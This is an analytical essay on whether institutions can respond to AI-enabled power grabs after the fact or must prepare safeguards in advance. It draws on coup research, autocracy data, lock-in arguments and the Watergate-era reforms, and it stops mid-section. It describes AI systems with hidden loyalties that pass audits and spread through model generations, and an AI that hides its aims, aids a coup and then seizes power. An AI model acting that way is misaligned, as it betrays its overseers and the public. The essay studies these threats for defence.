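# Reactive and Anticipatory Institutional Adaptation to AI-Enabled Power Grabs

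## What reactive and anticipatory adaptation are

Institutional adaptation is the way states and organisations change their rules or institutions when they find that people can misuse power. *Reactive adaptation* responds to an abuse that has already occurred, while *anticipatory adaptation* aims to prevent one that has not. A parliament that bans police wiretaps of its members after a wiretapping scandal adapts reactively. If it passes the same ban before any officer has tried to wiretap a member, it adapts in anticipation.

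Reactive adaptation works tolerably well for many abuses: officials misbehave, someone finds out, and the law changes. The choice between reactive and anticipatory adaptation matters much more when the abuse might remove the people who would discover it. The worry is that this could happen in an *AI-enabled power grab*, an illegitimate seizure or entrenchment of political power in which AI does work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. That cooperation matters because even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, clerks who will process the arrests and workers who will keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, the dictator can proceed without them.

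A power grab is only one way power can become concentrated. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Extreme power concentration*, distinguishes power grabs from two other ways AI might concentrate power. Economic forces could make some actors rich enough to bypass institutions, and AI could damage most people's ability to understand events and act together. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use a stricter definition for extreme concentration. AI must enable a small group to acquire power, the group must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. A junta that used AI to take over one country and fell five years later would have carried out a power grab without achieving extreme concentration in this sense.

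### Three routes to a power grab

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a coup in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They had in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at skills such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, which was well beyond any system that existed in April 2025.

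**AI loyal to an office-holder.** A military under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations, the robots will then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the military buys the robots. It can also happen in a civil service if a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put presidential directives first and run only minimal legal checks.

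An **AI with hidden loyalties** appears to serve its institution while secretly working for someone else. According to the paper, the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, who could order its internal AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to the one after it, until a later system ran military equipment. An audit at purchase may come too late, because by then the compromised systems can put great effort into passing it. The paper acknowledges that in 2025 it would have been very hard to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing, but predicts that it will get easier as AI takes over AI research and fewer humans watch the process.

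A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI systems could seize power even if the army uses no AI. In one of the report's scenarios, a company automates its own workforce, builds up a vast industrial base, and has its robots manufacture swarms of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up. In another, a head of state centralises AI development, wins landslides with AI-designed campaigns, stages a cyberattack that investigators blame on a foreign power, and uses the resulting emergency powers to remove the remaining opposition.

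The routes reinforce one another. For example, exclusive access makes it easier to plant a hidden loyalty. None of them requires control of a whole army, and coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the forces stayed out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists who might try to seize power: foreign enemies, people at the companies that build the military's systems, and those already in political power.

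### Coups and executive aggrandizement

Political scientists use "coup" more strictly than Forethought does. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They also exclude self-coups, in which a leader already in office seizes powers the constitution does not grant, and removed 52 of them from their data. By this definition, several of Forethought's scenarios are power grabs but not coups, because the company boss with the drones is outside the state and the president who dissolves the legislature is already the executive.

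It also covers a slower process, which Nancy Bermeo (2016) named *executive aggrandizement* in *On Democratic Backsliding*. In it, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, through legal channels and without a coup. By her definition, each change is either put to some sort of vote or decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a mandate for it. Her main examples are Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Ecuador under Rafael Correa. Self-coups, by contrast, had become rare. She counts five in the 1990s and one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013.

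Aggrandizement has been the typical way for democracies to decline over the last 25 years, according to the *Democracy Report 2026* from the V-Dem Institute, which scores countries on how democratic they are. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the United States under the second Trump presidency as showing clear signs of following that path. Aggrandizement is harder to react to in time than a coup, because people generally know when a coup has happened, whereas aggrandizement may have no single day on which the abuse occurs.

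### The chain that reactive adaptation depends on

Reactive adaptation can sound like one step, but it is six, and each depends on the one before:

1. *Abuse.* Someone misuses power.
2. *Detection.* Somebody outside the circle of those responsible finds out.
3. *Attribution.* Investigators establish who did it and how.
4. *Coalition.* Enough people with influence agree that the rules must change.
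5. *Enactment.* A legislature, a court or the voters adopt the change.
6. *Enforcement.* Officials apply the new rule, including to people who would rather they didn't.

Reform that actually binds anyone needs all of them. Suppose the abuse has happened, and each of the five remaining links holds with probability 0.9, given that the earlier ones held. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. At 0.8 per link it drops to about 0.33. (Nobody has measured these probabilities. The arithmetic only illustrates how a process can look sound at every step and still fail more often than it works.)

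Some links are weak even in ordinary politics. Abuses are hard to detect when they come in small pieces. Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* describes early backsliding as difficult for voters and even analysts to recognise. Small abuses also weaken coalitions. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman's study of sixteen cases, concludes that incremental abuses divide and disorient the opposition.

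The chain assumes that courts, legislatures, the press and the opposition survive the first abuse. Journalists do much of the detecting. Courts and committees of inquiry attribute responsibility, as the US Senate's Church Committee did for abuses by the intelligence agencies in the 1970s. Opposition parties build the coalition, legislatures enact reforms and courts enforce them. If the abuse disables these bodies, the chain breaks, however serious the abuse was and however many people would want reform if they knew of it.

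In Bermeo's two main cases, leaders damaged these links by lawful means and without AI. In Turkey, media owners who depended on government contracts had reason to keep their journalists quiet, and more than eighty journalists lost their jobs during the 2013 Gezi Park protests alone. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over judicial appointments and discipline, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges were gone. In Ecuador, Correa persuaded a newly elected constitutional assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its work.

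AI could weaken the same links further. Abuses often come to light because officials leak or refuse orders, and a leader who replaces those officials with loyal AI systems removes that risk. Hidden loyalties in these systems make attribution harder, because even people who saw a military system misbehave might not be able to tell whose orders it was following. Exclusive access to AI that is very good at persuasion and strategy would help a leader prevent a coalition from forming. If protesters did organise, their strikes would put less pressure on the leader in an economy that could run without them.

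### Hard cases

Real laws can be hard to sort using these two definitions. Even the Twenty-second Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice and seems plainly reactive, is a difficult case. George Washington stepped down after two terms, and his successors kept to the custom. Ulysses Grant and Theodore Roosevelt tried for a third term and failed. Franklin Roosevelt then won a third election in 1940 and a fourth in 1944, citing the danger of the war. He broke no law, so calling his third and fourth terms an abuse is a judgment, and Americans split on it largely by party.

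The reaction followed the chain slowly. Detection and attribution took no effort, but the coalition took years to form. Republicans wrote a two-term limit into their platforms in 1940 and 1944, but they did not regain Congress until the 1946 elections, after Roosevelt had died. Congress sent the amendment to the states in March 1947, and Minnesota became the thirty-sixth state to ratify it in February 1951, more than ten years after the election that prompted it. Chad Readler and Andy Nolan, who tell this history in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Term Limits Amendment* (2025), add that some of those who argued for ratification pointed to the country's recent encounters with dictatorships, so they were not responding only to Roosevelt.

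But the amendment could do nothing about Roosevelt, and its text exempted Harry Truman, the president at the time. No living person had won the presidency twice when it took effect, so it could constrain only future presidents, which makes it also anticipatory. It now bears on Donald Trump, who has won twice and has often talked of a third term. He has posted about another campaign and worn "2028" caps (Associated Press, *Trump still teases seeking a third term*, 2026). In August 2026 he called the law against a third term "very strong" (Roll Call, *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked*, 2026), but by October he was saying he believed he had the right to run (von Lehe, *Trump Floats Desperate Bid to Cling On to Power*, 2026).

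The amendment's wording also reflects what prompted it. Roosevelt had kept power by winning elections, and the amendment limits how many times a person can be elected president. According to the official commentary in the Constitution Annotated's *Twenty-Second Amendment* (2022), Congress rejected broader language that would have made a two-term president ineligible to *hold* the office. That leaves open whether such a person could become vice president and then succeed to the presidency. Readler and Nolan quote a scholar who thinks the stronger view is that this would be barred too, but no court has had to decide.

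The separation of powers is harder to classify. The framers of the US Constitution divided power among branches before there had been a president to abuse the office, so they were anticipating abuse. The Reagan Library describes a fear during their debates that a president serving for life would turn the country into an "elective monarchy". The framers had in mind any ambitious person in a powerful office, and no particular technology. This kind of anticipation lasts well because it does not depend on guessing the method of abuse, but it may miss a method that nobody imagined. 80,000 Hours argues that existing checks and balances developed in a world that runs on human labour, and that a large gap in AI capabilities could undermine them.

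A country may also pass a law because of what happened in another. Suppose a president uses military robots to shut down a legislature, and a neighbouring country responds by forbidding any one person to command that many robots. The law is anticipatory in the neighbouring country because its own courts and parliament are untouched, though the same law would be reactive in the first country if anyone there could still pass it. The neighbour's lawmakers get evidence about how the abuse works without having suffered it.

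Reactive and anticipatory adaptation form a spectrum. A law is more anticipatory the more lawmakers have to infer about an abuse rather than know from experience. Responses to partial abuses and disputes fall in between. For example, Stead and Hobbs call the 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power. A rule made in response would react to that dispute while anticipating a much larger event.

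A safeguard is therefore anticipatory only with respect to a specific threat. The Twenty-second Amendment is already in place as a safeguard against a president who wants to win a third election. It is a doubtful safeguard against a president who returns through the vice presidency. It offers very little protection against a president whose robots will clear the Capitol on command, because a term limit works only if the people who print ballots, count votes and guard buildings treat the term as over.

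### The dispute

The argument for acting first is that reactive adaptation needs institutions that still work after the abuse. A successful AI-enabled power grab may leave none, and those who lost power may have no realistic means of regaining it. Safeguards therefore have to be in place beforehand, which according to Forethought means by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. Supporters of early action can also point to slower abuses. Of the 28 democracies on the V-Dem Institute's current list of countries becoming more autocratic, 15 have already broken down. The political scientist Carolina Plescia, in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, stresses early action because damaged institutions are much harder to restore. Bergamini (2026), in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, told the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly that rules for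 AI are already late.

The argument for reacting is that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled power grab of the kind Forethought describes, so lawmakers who act now are guessing at its form and may restrict the wrong things. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. Some could end up serving the incumbents they were meant to restrain. Democracies can also recover from partial abuses. Brazil and Poland are regaining lost ground in V-Dem's data, and in the European Center for Populism Studies' interview *Prof. Corrales*, Javier Corrales, a scholar of backsliding, disputes the belief that decline is almost irreversible. Even 80,000 Hours, which ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, allows that society might adjust without special effort and that badly executed plans could backfire. On this view, institutions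 do better to keep themselves in good working order and write specific rules once a specific abuse has occurred.

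## Whether a successful seizure could be undone

The case for acting first comes down to an argument about irreversibility. Forethought supplies most of its steps, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supplies the one about time:

1. Advanced AI could let a small group seize a state.
2. Rulers have so far lost power mainly because they depend on people who can defect.
3. AI can take over those people's work.
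4. A successful seizure may therefore leave no institution in the country able to learn from it.
5. Effective safeguards take a long time to build.

If all five hold, the safeguards have to exist before the threat does. The argument doesn't need certainty at any step. Even a one-in-five chance that nobody could respond afterwards would be a reason not to rely on responding afterwards. (How much cost that chance justifies is a separate question, for decision theory.)

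The claim that a small group could seize a state, and every later step in the argument, depends on a forecast being roughly right. Forethought calculates that if AI can do as much as a human brain with the same computing power by 2030, AI companies could run millions or billions of copies around the clock. These copies could do far more work on weapons research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now. The danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of the others, though Forethought considers it serious even with several similarly advanced companies.

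### What counts as irreversible

People use "irreversible" for very different lengths of time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a loss of human influence as permanent only when people have no realistic way left to restore it. Most seizures of power in history fall well short of that standard.

Some seizures of power last years and others last generations. Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia from 1987 until he fled in January 2011. Many of the people he had shut out of politics were still around, and the soldiers and officials who had backed him until a few weeks earlier helped move the country towards democracy. Francisco Franco, by contrast, won the Spanish civil war in 1939 and held power until he died in 1975. Spain held its next free general election in 1977, and most of the people who voted had been too young to vote in the previous one, in 1936.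 A permanent seizure would be one that nobody ever reverses, so no historical case can be confirmed as permanent.

Tunisia and Spain both rebuilt institutions that could learn from dictatorship, but they did so decades late, after great harm to the people who lived under it. Only a permanent seizure would make reactive adaptation strictly impossible.

The three lengths differ in how likely a regime is to end in any given year. The best data come from *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz), which identifies 280 autocratic regimes in 110 countries between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by its basic rules for choosing leaders and policies, including the informal rule about which group the leaders come from. Communist China therefore counts as one regime since 1949, despite several changes of leader, while Iran has had two since 1925, the monarchy and the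 clerical state that replaced it. About 13% of military regimes ended each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

If a regime has the same chance *p* of ending every year, it survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and lasts 1/*p* years on average. Real regimes don't have constant rates, but the formula gives a sense of scale:

| Yearly chance of ending | Average length | Chance of lasting 30 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
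|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 8 years | 2% | almost none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 50 years | 55% | 13% |
| 0.1% (hypothetical) | 1,000 years | 97% | 90% |

To make a seizure last generations, AI would only have to make the new regime as durable as an ordinary post-war monarchy. To have an even chance of lasting a century, the regime would need an annual risk of ending of about 0.7%, a third of the monarchies' rate. Permanence is a much stronger claim, because that risk would have to drop almost to zero and stay there.

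### How autocrats have lost power

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined dictators who served between 1946 and 2008. Roughly two-thirds of them, 303 in all, lost power by non-constitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew 205 of those 303 (68%), popular uprisings removed 32, and foreign intervention removed 16. Insiders therefore overthrew about 45% of all the dictators in the data, which is good evidence that rulers fall because they depend on people who can turn on them.

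Steven Feldstein, who studies technology and repression, told the Human Rights Foundation that autocrats most often lost power through coups from the end of the Second World War through the late 1980s. By contrast, Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes a tally in which protests unseated 10 of the 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, and another 19 lost power through elections, many of them after mass protest campaigns.

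Protests and elections also depend on defection, though by different people. A ruler facing a crowd needs soldiers who will fire on it, and one who has lost an election needs officials who will falsify the count. So the claim about dependence still holds, but the usurper's job is harder because more groups could defect. A ruler who automated only the presidential guard might be safe from a palace coup and still fall to a general strike. To be safe from both, the ruler would have to automate a much larger part of the state and the workforce.

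The insider count also overstates how reversible past seizures of power were, because removing a dictator often leaves the dictatorship in place. In the data that Geddes and colleagues collected, the average leader lasted about seven years and the average regime about twice as long. About 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and more than half of those regime changes led to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of ousted dictators were followed by democracy. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle. Protesters drove out the Shah of Iran, but a different dictatorship replaced his.

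A regime run by a lone usurper with loyal AI would most resemble what Geddes and colleagues call a personalist regime, in which one person controls policy and the security forces without a strong party or a unified military. They find preliminary evidence that such regimes are less likely than others to democratise when they break down. One reason may be that their rulers have more to fear from losing power. Of personalist dictators who lost office, 69% faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in dominant-party regimes. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personalist leaders escaped punishment. A ruler facing those odds has little reason to negotiate a way out, and if AI replaced the ruler's allies, the people best placed to force a negotiation would be gone.

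Dictatorships may also have become more durable before advanced AI arrived. Democracy Digest cites an analysis by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright finding that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and has lasted nearly 25 years since then. They link the increase to digital tools. The timing fits, but the end of the Cold War also changed how often coups happened and who funded them, and weaker regimes may have fallen earlier, leaving more durable ones in the later data. These figures alone can't show how much of the increase is due to technology.

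### Whether AI can replace the people who defect

Forethought's claim is about future machines, since robots still need significant technical progress before they could match people at every task. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

Some autocrats have started anyway. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article that Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. They argue that dictators have long needed capable subordinates, but a capable general is also the one best placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. AI offers a way out of this, because the ruler can use it to watch subordinates more closely or to do without them.

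According to Gunitsky, a Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 state databases and picked out 8,700 officials who seemed to be stealing public money or favouring relatives. Other examples involve replacing people with AI. The head of the Russian network RT has said that some of its news anchors aren't real people, which she likes because the police can't arrest them. Such anchors also can't protest on air, as the editor Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she interrupted a Russian television broadcast with an anti-war sign. The United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years.

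Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that this frees the ruler from depending on others. Someone has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. A dictator who used to depend on thousands of officials now depends on a few engineers, whom Gunitsky and Schneier call "digital praetorians" after the Roman emperors' bodyguard. These engineers decide which threats the software flags and what information reaches the ruler. If a challenger marched on the capital, they could delay the alerts by a few hours. Russia already behaves as though such people are hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and exempted IT workers from the mobilisation that autumn.

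This is a good objection to the automated state that Moscow or Abu Dhabi could build soon. It has less force against Forethought's scenario, in which AI outperforms human experts at AI research and could also do the praetorians' job. Gunitsky assumes that AI systems won't run themselves for the foreseeable future, and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they soon would. The disagreement is largely about when AI systems will run themselves, and a safeguard that takes ten years to build has to suit the AI that exists when it is finished.

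Even if the engineers keep their leverage, it may not help anyone else. In the second century, the Praetorian Guard auctioned the Roman Empire to the highest bidder. Engineers could similarly sell out one ruler to another, producing the kind of transition from autocracy to autocracy that Geddes and colleagues found to be common.

Relying on prediction gives automated rule a different weakness, which *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone risky. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also targets more innocent people, who may become opponents as a result. Raising it to spare them means missing more real threats.

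The problem is severe because real plotters are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults are plotting, and the software flags 99% of plotters and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will be plotters. Raising the threshold until the software flags only one innocent person in 10,000 cuts the false alarms to about 1,000, but the software might then miss half the plotters. Better software reduces this tradeoff but doesn't eliminate it, particularly since people adapt to surveillance and local officials have reasons to manipulate the numbers.

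Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, under which local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022, protests broke out across the country, and people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained nothing to censor. On December 7, Beijing abruptly loosened the rules.

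But the Communist Party kept power throughout, so the example shows a regime correcting a serious mistake rather than collapsing. The dilemma also depends on backlash hurting the regime, which it does mainly because angry people can strike or the police sent to disperse them might hesitate. A ruler with robot police and an automated economy could tolerate many more false alarms. So the calibration dilemma seriously limits surveillance by itself, but limits it less once AI also does the enforcing.

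Whether AI will do the enforcing is the harder question. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance alone is not enough, because autocrats still need people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk or disobey. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, worries that close surveillance could secure obedience even without robots, because it would root out officials who leak, stall and refuse. She thinks new legal protections could prevent this. The history of Zero Trust supports Lian so far. The officials under its scrutiny pressured local governments, which began rolling it back in 2019, but this depended on the government still needing those officials.

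### Whether damaged institutions recover

*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) gives grounds for optimism. It uses V-Dem data from 1900 onwards to count "U-turns", in which a period of democratic decline is closely followed by a period of democratisation. A decline is defined as a fall of at least 0.1 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Since 1900, 52% of declines have become U-turns, rising to 73% over the last thirty years. About 90% of U-turns restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy, so a little under half of all declines since 1900 ended with the country at least as democratic as before.

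Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr replied in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025) that this counts recoveries too early. They followed countries for longer after their recoveries and found that roughly nine in ten recent recoveries were short-lived. In Tunisia the reversal took longer, with President Kais Saied suspending the elected parliament ten years after Ben Ali fled.

If 73% of recent declines turn around and a tenth of those turnarounds last, about 7% of declines end in a lasting recovery. That figure is very rough because the two studies count slightly different cases, but lasting recovery still looks much rarer than the 73% alone would imply. Countries usually seem to alternate between decline and recovery.

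Alternating between recovery and relapse is bad, but it isn't irreversible. If a country recovers for five years, its courts and legislature can use that time to learn from what happened. The relapses suggest that many countries don't use the time well, or that their reforms don't last. That is a reason to improve reactive adaptation, but it doesn't show that reactive adaptation is impossible.

Neither study examines a successful AI-enabled power grab. Most of their episodes are partial declines, often by executive aggrandizement, in which some courts and elections kept working. Each recovery also depended on voters who turned out, election officials who counted honestly, and soldiers who stayed in barracks. The 52% would be a poor guide if a ruler no longer needed any of these people, but it is more reassuring if human cooperation remains necessary.

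AI may also help people trying to undo a seizure. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, accept that it has become a crucial tool of repression, but argue that activists can use it to organise and resist, and that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption. These benefits matter most where the opposition can get AI about as good as the ruler's. In Forethought's worst cases, a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems, so the opposition would have much weaker ones.

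### Lock-in

Even in very durable regimes, rulers die and their successors want different things, and no amount of repression prevents this. The claim that a seizure might be permanent depends on AI removing this weakness. People who study the long-term future call the result *lock-in*, meaning that power keeps serving one set of aims and nobody can change that.

Lukas Finnveden, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, explained how this could happen in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), written with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A ruler's aims normally get lost over time, because even a written constitution needs interpreters, who change their minds or retire. An AI system with those aims is a digital file, and engineers can already keep a file's contents the same, by copying it and repairing errors, for as long as someone maintains the hardware.

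The working systems might still drift as they learn, so the regime could store the original version, regularly compare its judgments with theirs, and replace any systems that had drifted. It could also run the stored version to ask about situations the ruler had never considered. Copies in many places would protect against fires and sabotage, and AI workers and soldiers would handle everything else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could competently pursue almost any set of aims for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

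That conclusion is about what would be technically possible, and it depends on demanding conditions. One is that no outside power can destroy the institution. The argument considers a case where most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. A single usurper would not start with those advantages. Another condition is that developers have learned to give AI systems the aims they intend. If they haven't, the seizure might fail from the ruler's point of view. Forethought also considers that an AI that hid its real aims could help with the coup and later take power for itself, which would not return control to the public.

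A ruler would also have to want lock-in. Someone who cares about family or personal glory may not care what happens in ten thousand years, and a junta may never agree on which aims to preserve. Still, a ruler might set up part of this machinery for ordinary reasons, such as stopping a successor from undoing a favourite policy. Death and succession would then no longer add to the yearly failure rates above, and the remaining risk of collapse would come mostly from other countries and technical failure.

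### Learning by other states

A seizure in one country leaves the institutions of every other country intact. Their courts and parliaments can study what happened, as in the earlier example of a country that limits military robots after a neighbour's president misuses them. So the claim that nobody would be left to learn is false for most countries.

Foreign institutions might help undo a seizure as well as learn from it. Most autocracies can't build the strongest AI systems themselves, as Gunitsky points out, so they rent them. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' plans, under American law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A usurper whose police and tax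 office ran on rented models could lose access to them through a similar decision. But the supplier might be willing to keep serving the usurper. Gulf monarchies have hired foreign guards for years because foreigners have few local loyalties. Foreign intervention also removed only about one in twenty of the 303 dictators in Svolik's count who lost power by non-constitutional means.

Forethought replies that if AI development became very fast, the country with the best AI could gain extreme dominance over all the other powers. Whoever seized power there could then go on to control the rest, leaving no neighbour unaffected. In April 2025, Forethought considered the United States the leader, with China a possible successor.

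Whether a seizure could be undone depends mainly on how large the leading AI state's advantage would become. If rivals stayed close behind, they could arm themselves and learn from what happened there. Forethought expects that once AI does AI research better than people, the leading project could pull far ahead. Even then, turning better AI into control over other countries takes factories and weapons, and a rival with nuclear weapons would be hard to coerce in the meantime. World domination therefore seems less likely than a lasting seizure within one state. But the objection that countries can learn from seizures abroad is weakest for the leading AI state, where the stakes are highest. Unlike Belgium or Kenya, that state has almost no reason to think that another country could suffer a seizure first.

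### Gradual loss of control

Forethought's scenarios mostly end with a recognisable event, such as drones over the capital. Control might instead be lost slowly, which at first seems to favour reactive adaptation because there is time to notice a problem and change course. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself take away people's power, since people may keep the right to overrule the AI and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

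However, a slow process may never produce an abuse for institutions to react to. In the sequence Sienicki and Sienicki describe, people first transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic means of getting it back, possibly without a single decisive incident. For example, a government might automate its tax audits, then its benefits appeals, and then the dispatch of its police. Each time, it might keep the old staff for a year in case something goes wrong, then let them go when nothing does. After ten years without a scandal to investigate, a president could start using the system against opponents, when the people who could have run the state without it have already retired.

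Countries have reversed some cases of executive aggrandizement, which is also gradual, so a slow seizure may be reversible too. But people need to agree in advance when to stop such a change. A legislature could, for example, require automation to pause if a ministry falls below a certain number of trained human staff. That threshold would give people a clear moment to respond to, but it would be an anticipatory safeguard, adopted before any abuse.

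### The time that safeguards need

The last step in the argument is the prediction in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human decisions and institutional schedules stay roughly as slow as they are. The paper illustrates this by imagining the last century at ten times the pace. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real crisis that with only 24 hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". At ten times the pace, the ten years between Roosevelt's third election and the Twenty-second Amendment would bring a century of new technology.

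Even if institutions are slow, lawmakers need to start on a safeguard before the threat is obvious only if it takes longer to build than the warning lasts. If a safeguard takes eight years and the danger becomes obvious three years before anyone could seize power, they have to start five years before it is obvious. If the safeguard takes two years, they can wait until the danger is obvious. A clause in a government's contract with an AI supplier could take weeks to write, while a constitutional amendment can take a decade. A failed attempt could provide the warning, if it comes before a successful one and institutions respond to it.

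Governments can move very fast when someone already has the necessary power. Schneier (2026) recounts in *Essays* that Anthropic released its Fable model on June 9, 2026 and that the government restricted it three days later. No legislature had to vote, because the executive could use existing export controls. A response this fast protects the public only if the executive is not the one seizing power, and Forethought considers heads of state among the most likely culprits. If the threat comes from the president, the response has to come from Congress or the courts, which are much slower.

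## How institutions learned from Watergate and the Church Committee

In the 1970s, Congress and the courts stopped a president and exposed intelligence agencies that had broken the law under several presidents. Congress then passed a series of laws to prevent similar abuses. This is probably the best case for reactive adaptation, because every step worked, from detection to enforcement. The last of the main reforms dates from 1978, so there is also a long record of how well they worked.

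### How the abuses came to light

| Abuse | Responsible | Began | Became public | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK, the collection of international telegrams | National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors | 1945 | 1975 | 30 years |
| Opening of private mail to and from the Soviet Union | CIA | 1953 | 1974 | about 21 years |
| COINTELPRO, the disruption of domestic political groups | FBI | 1956 | 1971 | 15 years |
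| Watergate, a break-in and its cover-up | Richard Nixon's campaign and White House | 1972 | break-in at once, proof of Nixon's role in 1974 | about 2 years |

COINTELPRO began as an FBI effort to disrupt the Communist Party and spread to civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. In 1964, the FBI sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he read as urging him to kill himself. Activists and a journalist, rather than a court or committee, uncovered the programme. On March 8, 1971, the activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files to newspapers and members of Congress. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, ended the programme the next month. One of the stolen papers contained the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for documents that explained it and got them in December 1973.

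The CIA opened more than 200,000 letters. It stopped in 1973, before the public knew about the project, because the chief postal inspector, William Cotter, refused to keep cooperating unless someone more senior approved it. That year, the CIA's director learned that the agency had helped one of the Watergate conspirators, and he ordered employees to report anything else that might have violated its charter. Their reports filled nearly 700 pages. Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* heard about them, and in December 1974 he reported that the CIA had spied illegally on the anti-war movement and inspected Americans' mail.

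A month later, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate. Its committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho, interviewed about 800 people and reviewed 110,000 documents before publishing its final report in April 1976. During the inquiry, the public learned of SHAMROCK, a program in which three telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since the end of the Second World War. By the 1970s, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 messages a month.

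Detection worked, but it took decades, a good deal of luck, and people willing to break the law or their employer's rules.

### From exposure to law

Watergate was easier to attribute because the burglars were careless. Police caught five men in the Democratic Party's offices in June 1972. The men's address books led investigators to a former White House consultant, and their cash led to Nixon's campaign. Tying Nixon himself to the cover-up was much harder, and became possible only after an aide, Alexander Butterfield, told Senate investigators that a system automatically recorded Nixon's conversations.

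Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the special prosecutor who was demanding the tapes. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and a third official carried out the order. After a public outcry, Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, who took the demand to the Supreme Court. In July 1974 the Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes, and he did. One of them recorded him approving a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation. He resigned on August 9, sixteen days after the ruling.

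Democrats controlled both houses of Congress during both investigations, so the president's party couldn't block them. But Republican support also mattered. Six of the seventeen Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee voted for the first article of impeachment against Nixon, and senior Republicans told him that he had little support left in the Senate. The Church Committee won support from both parties more easily, since the abuses it found went back to Franklin Roosevelt and reflected badly on presidents from both.

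Congress passed the main reforms between November 1973 and October 1978. The law that put surveillance like SHAMROCK under court supervision came 33 years after SHAMROCK began. An AI-enabled power grab might leave institutions far less time to respond.

### What became of the reforms

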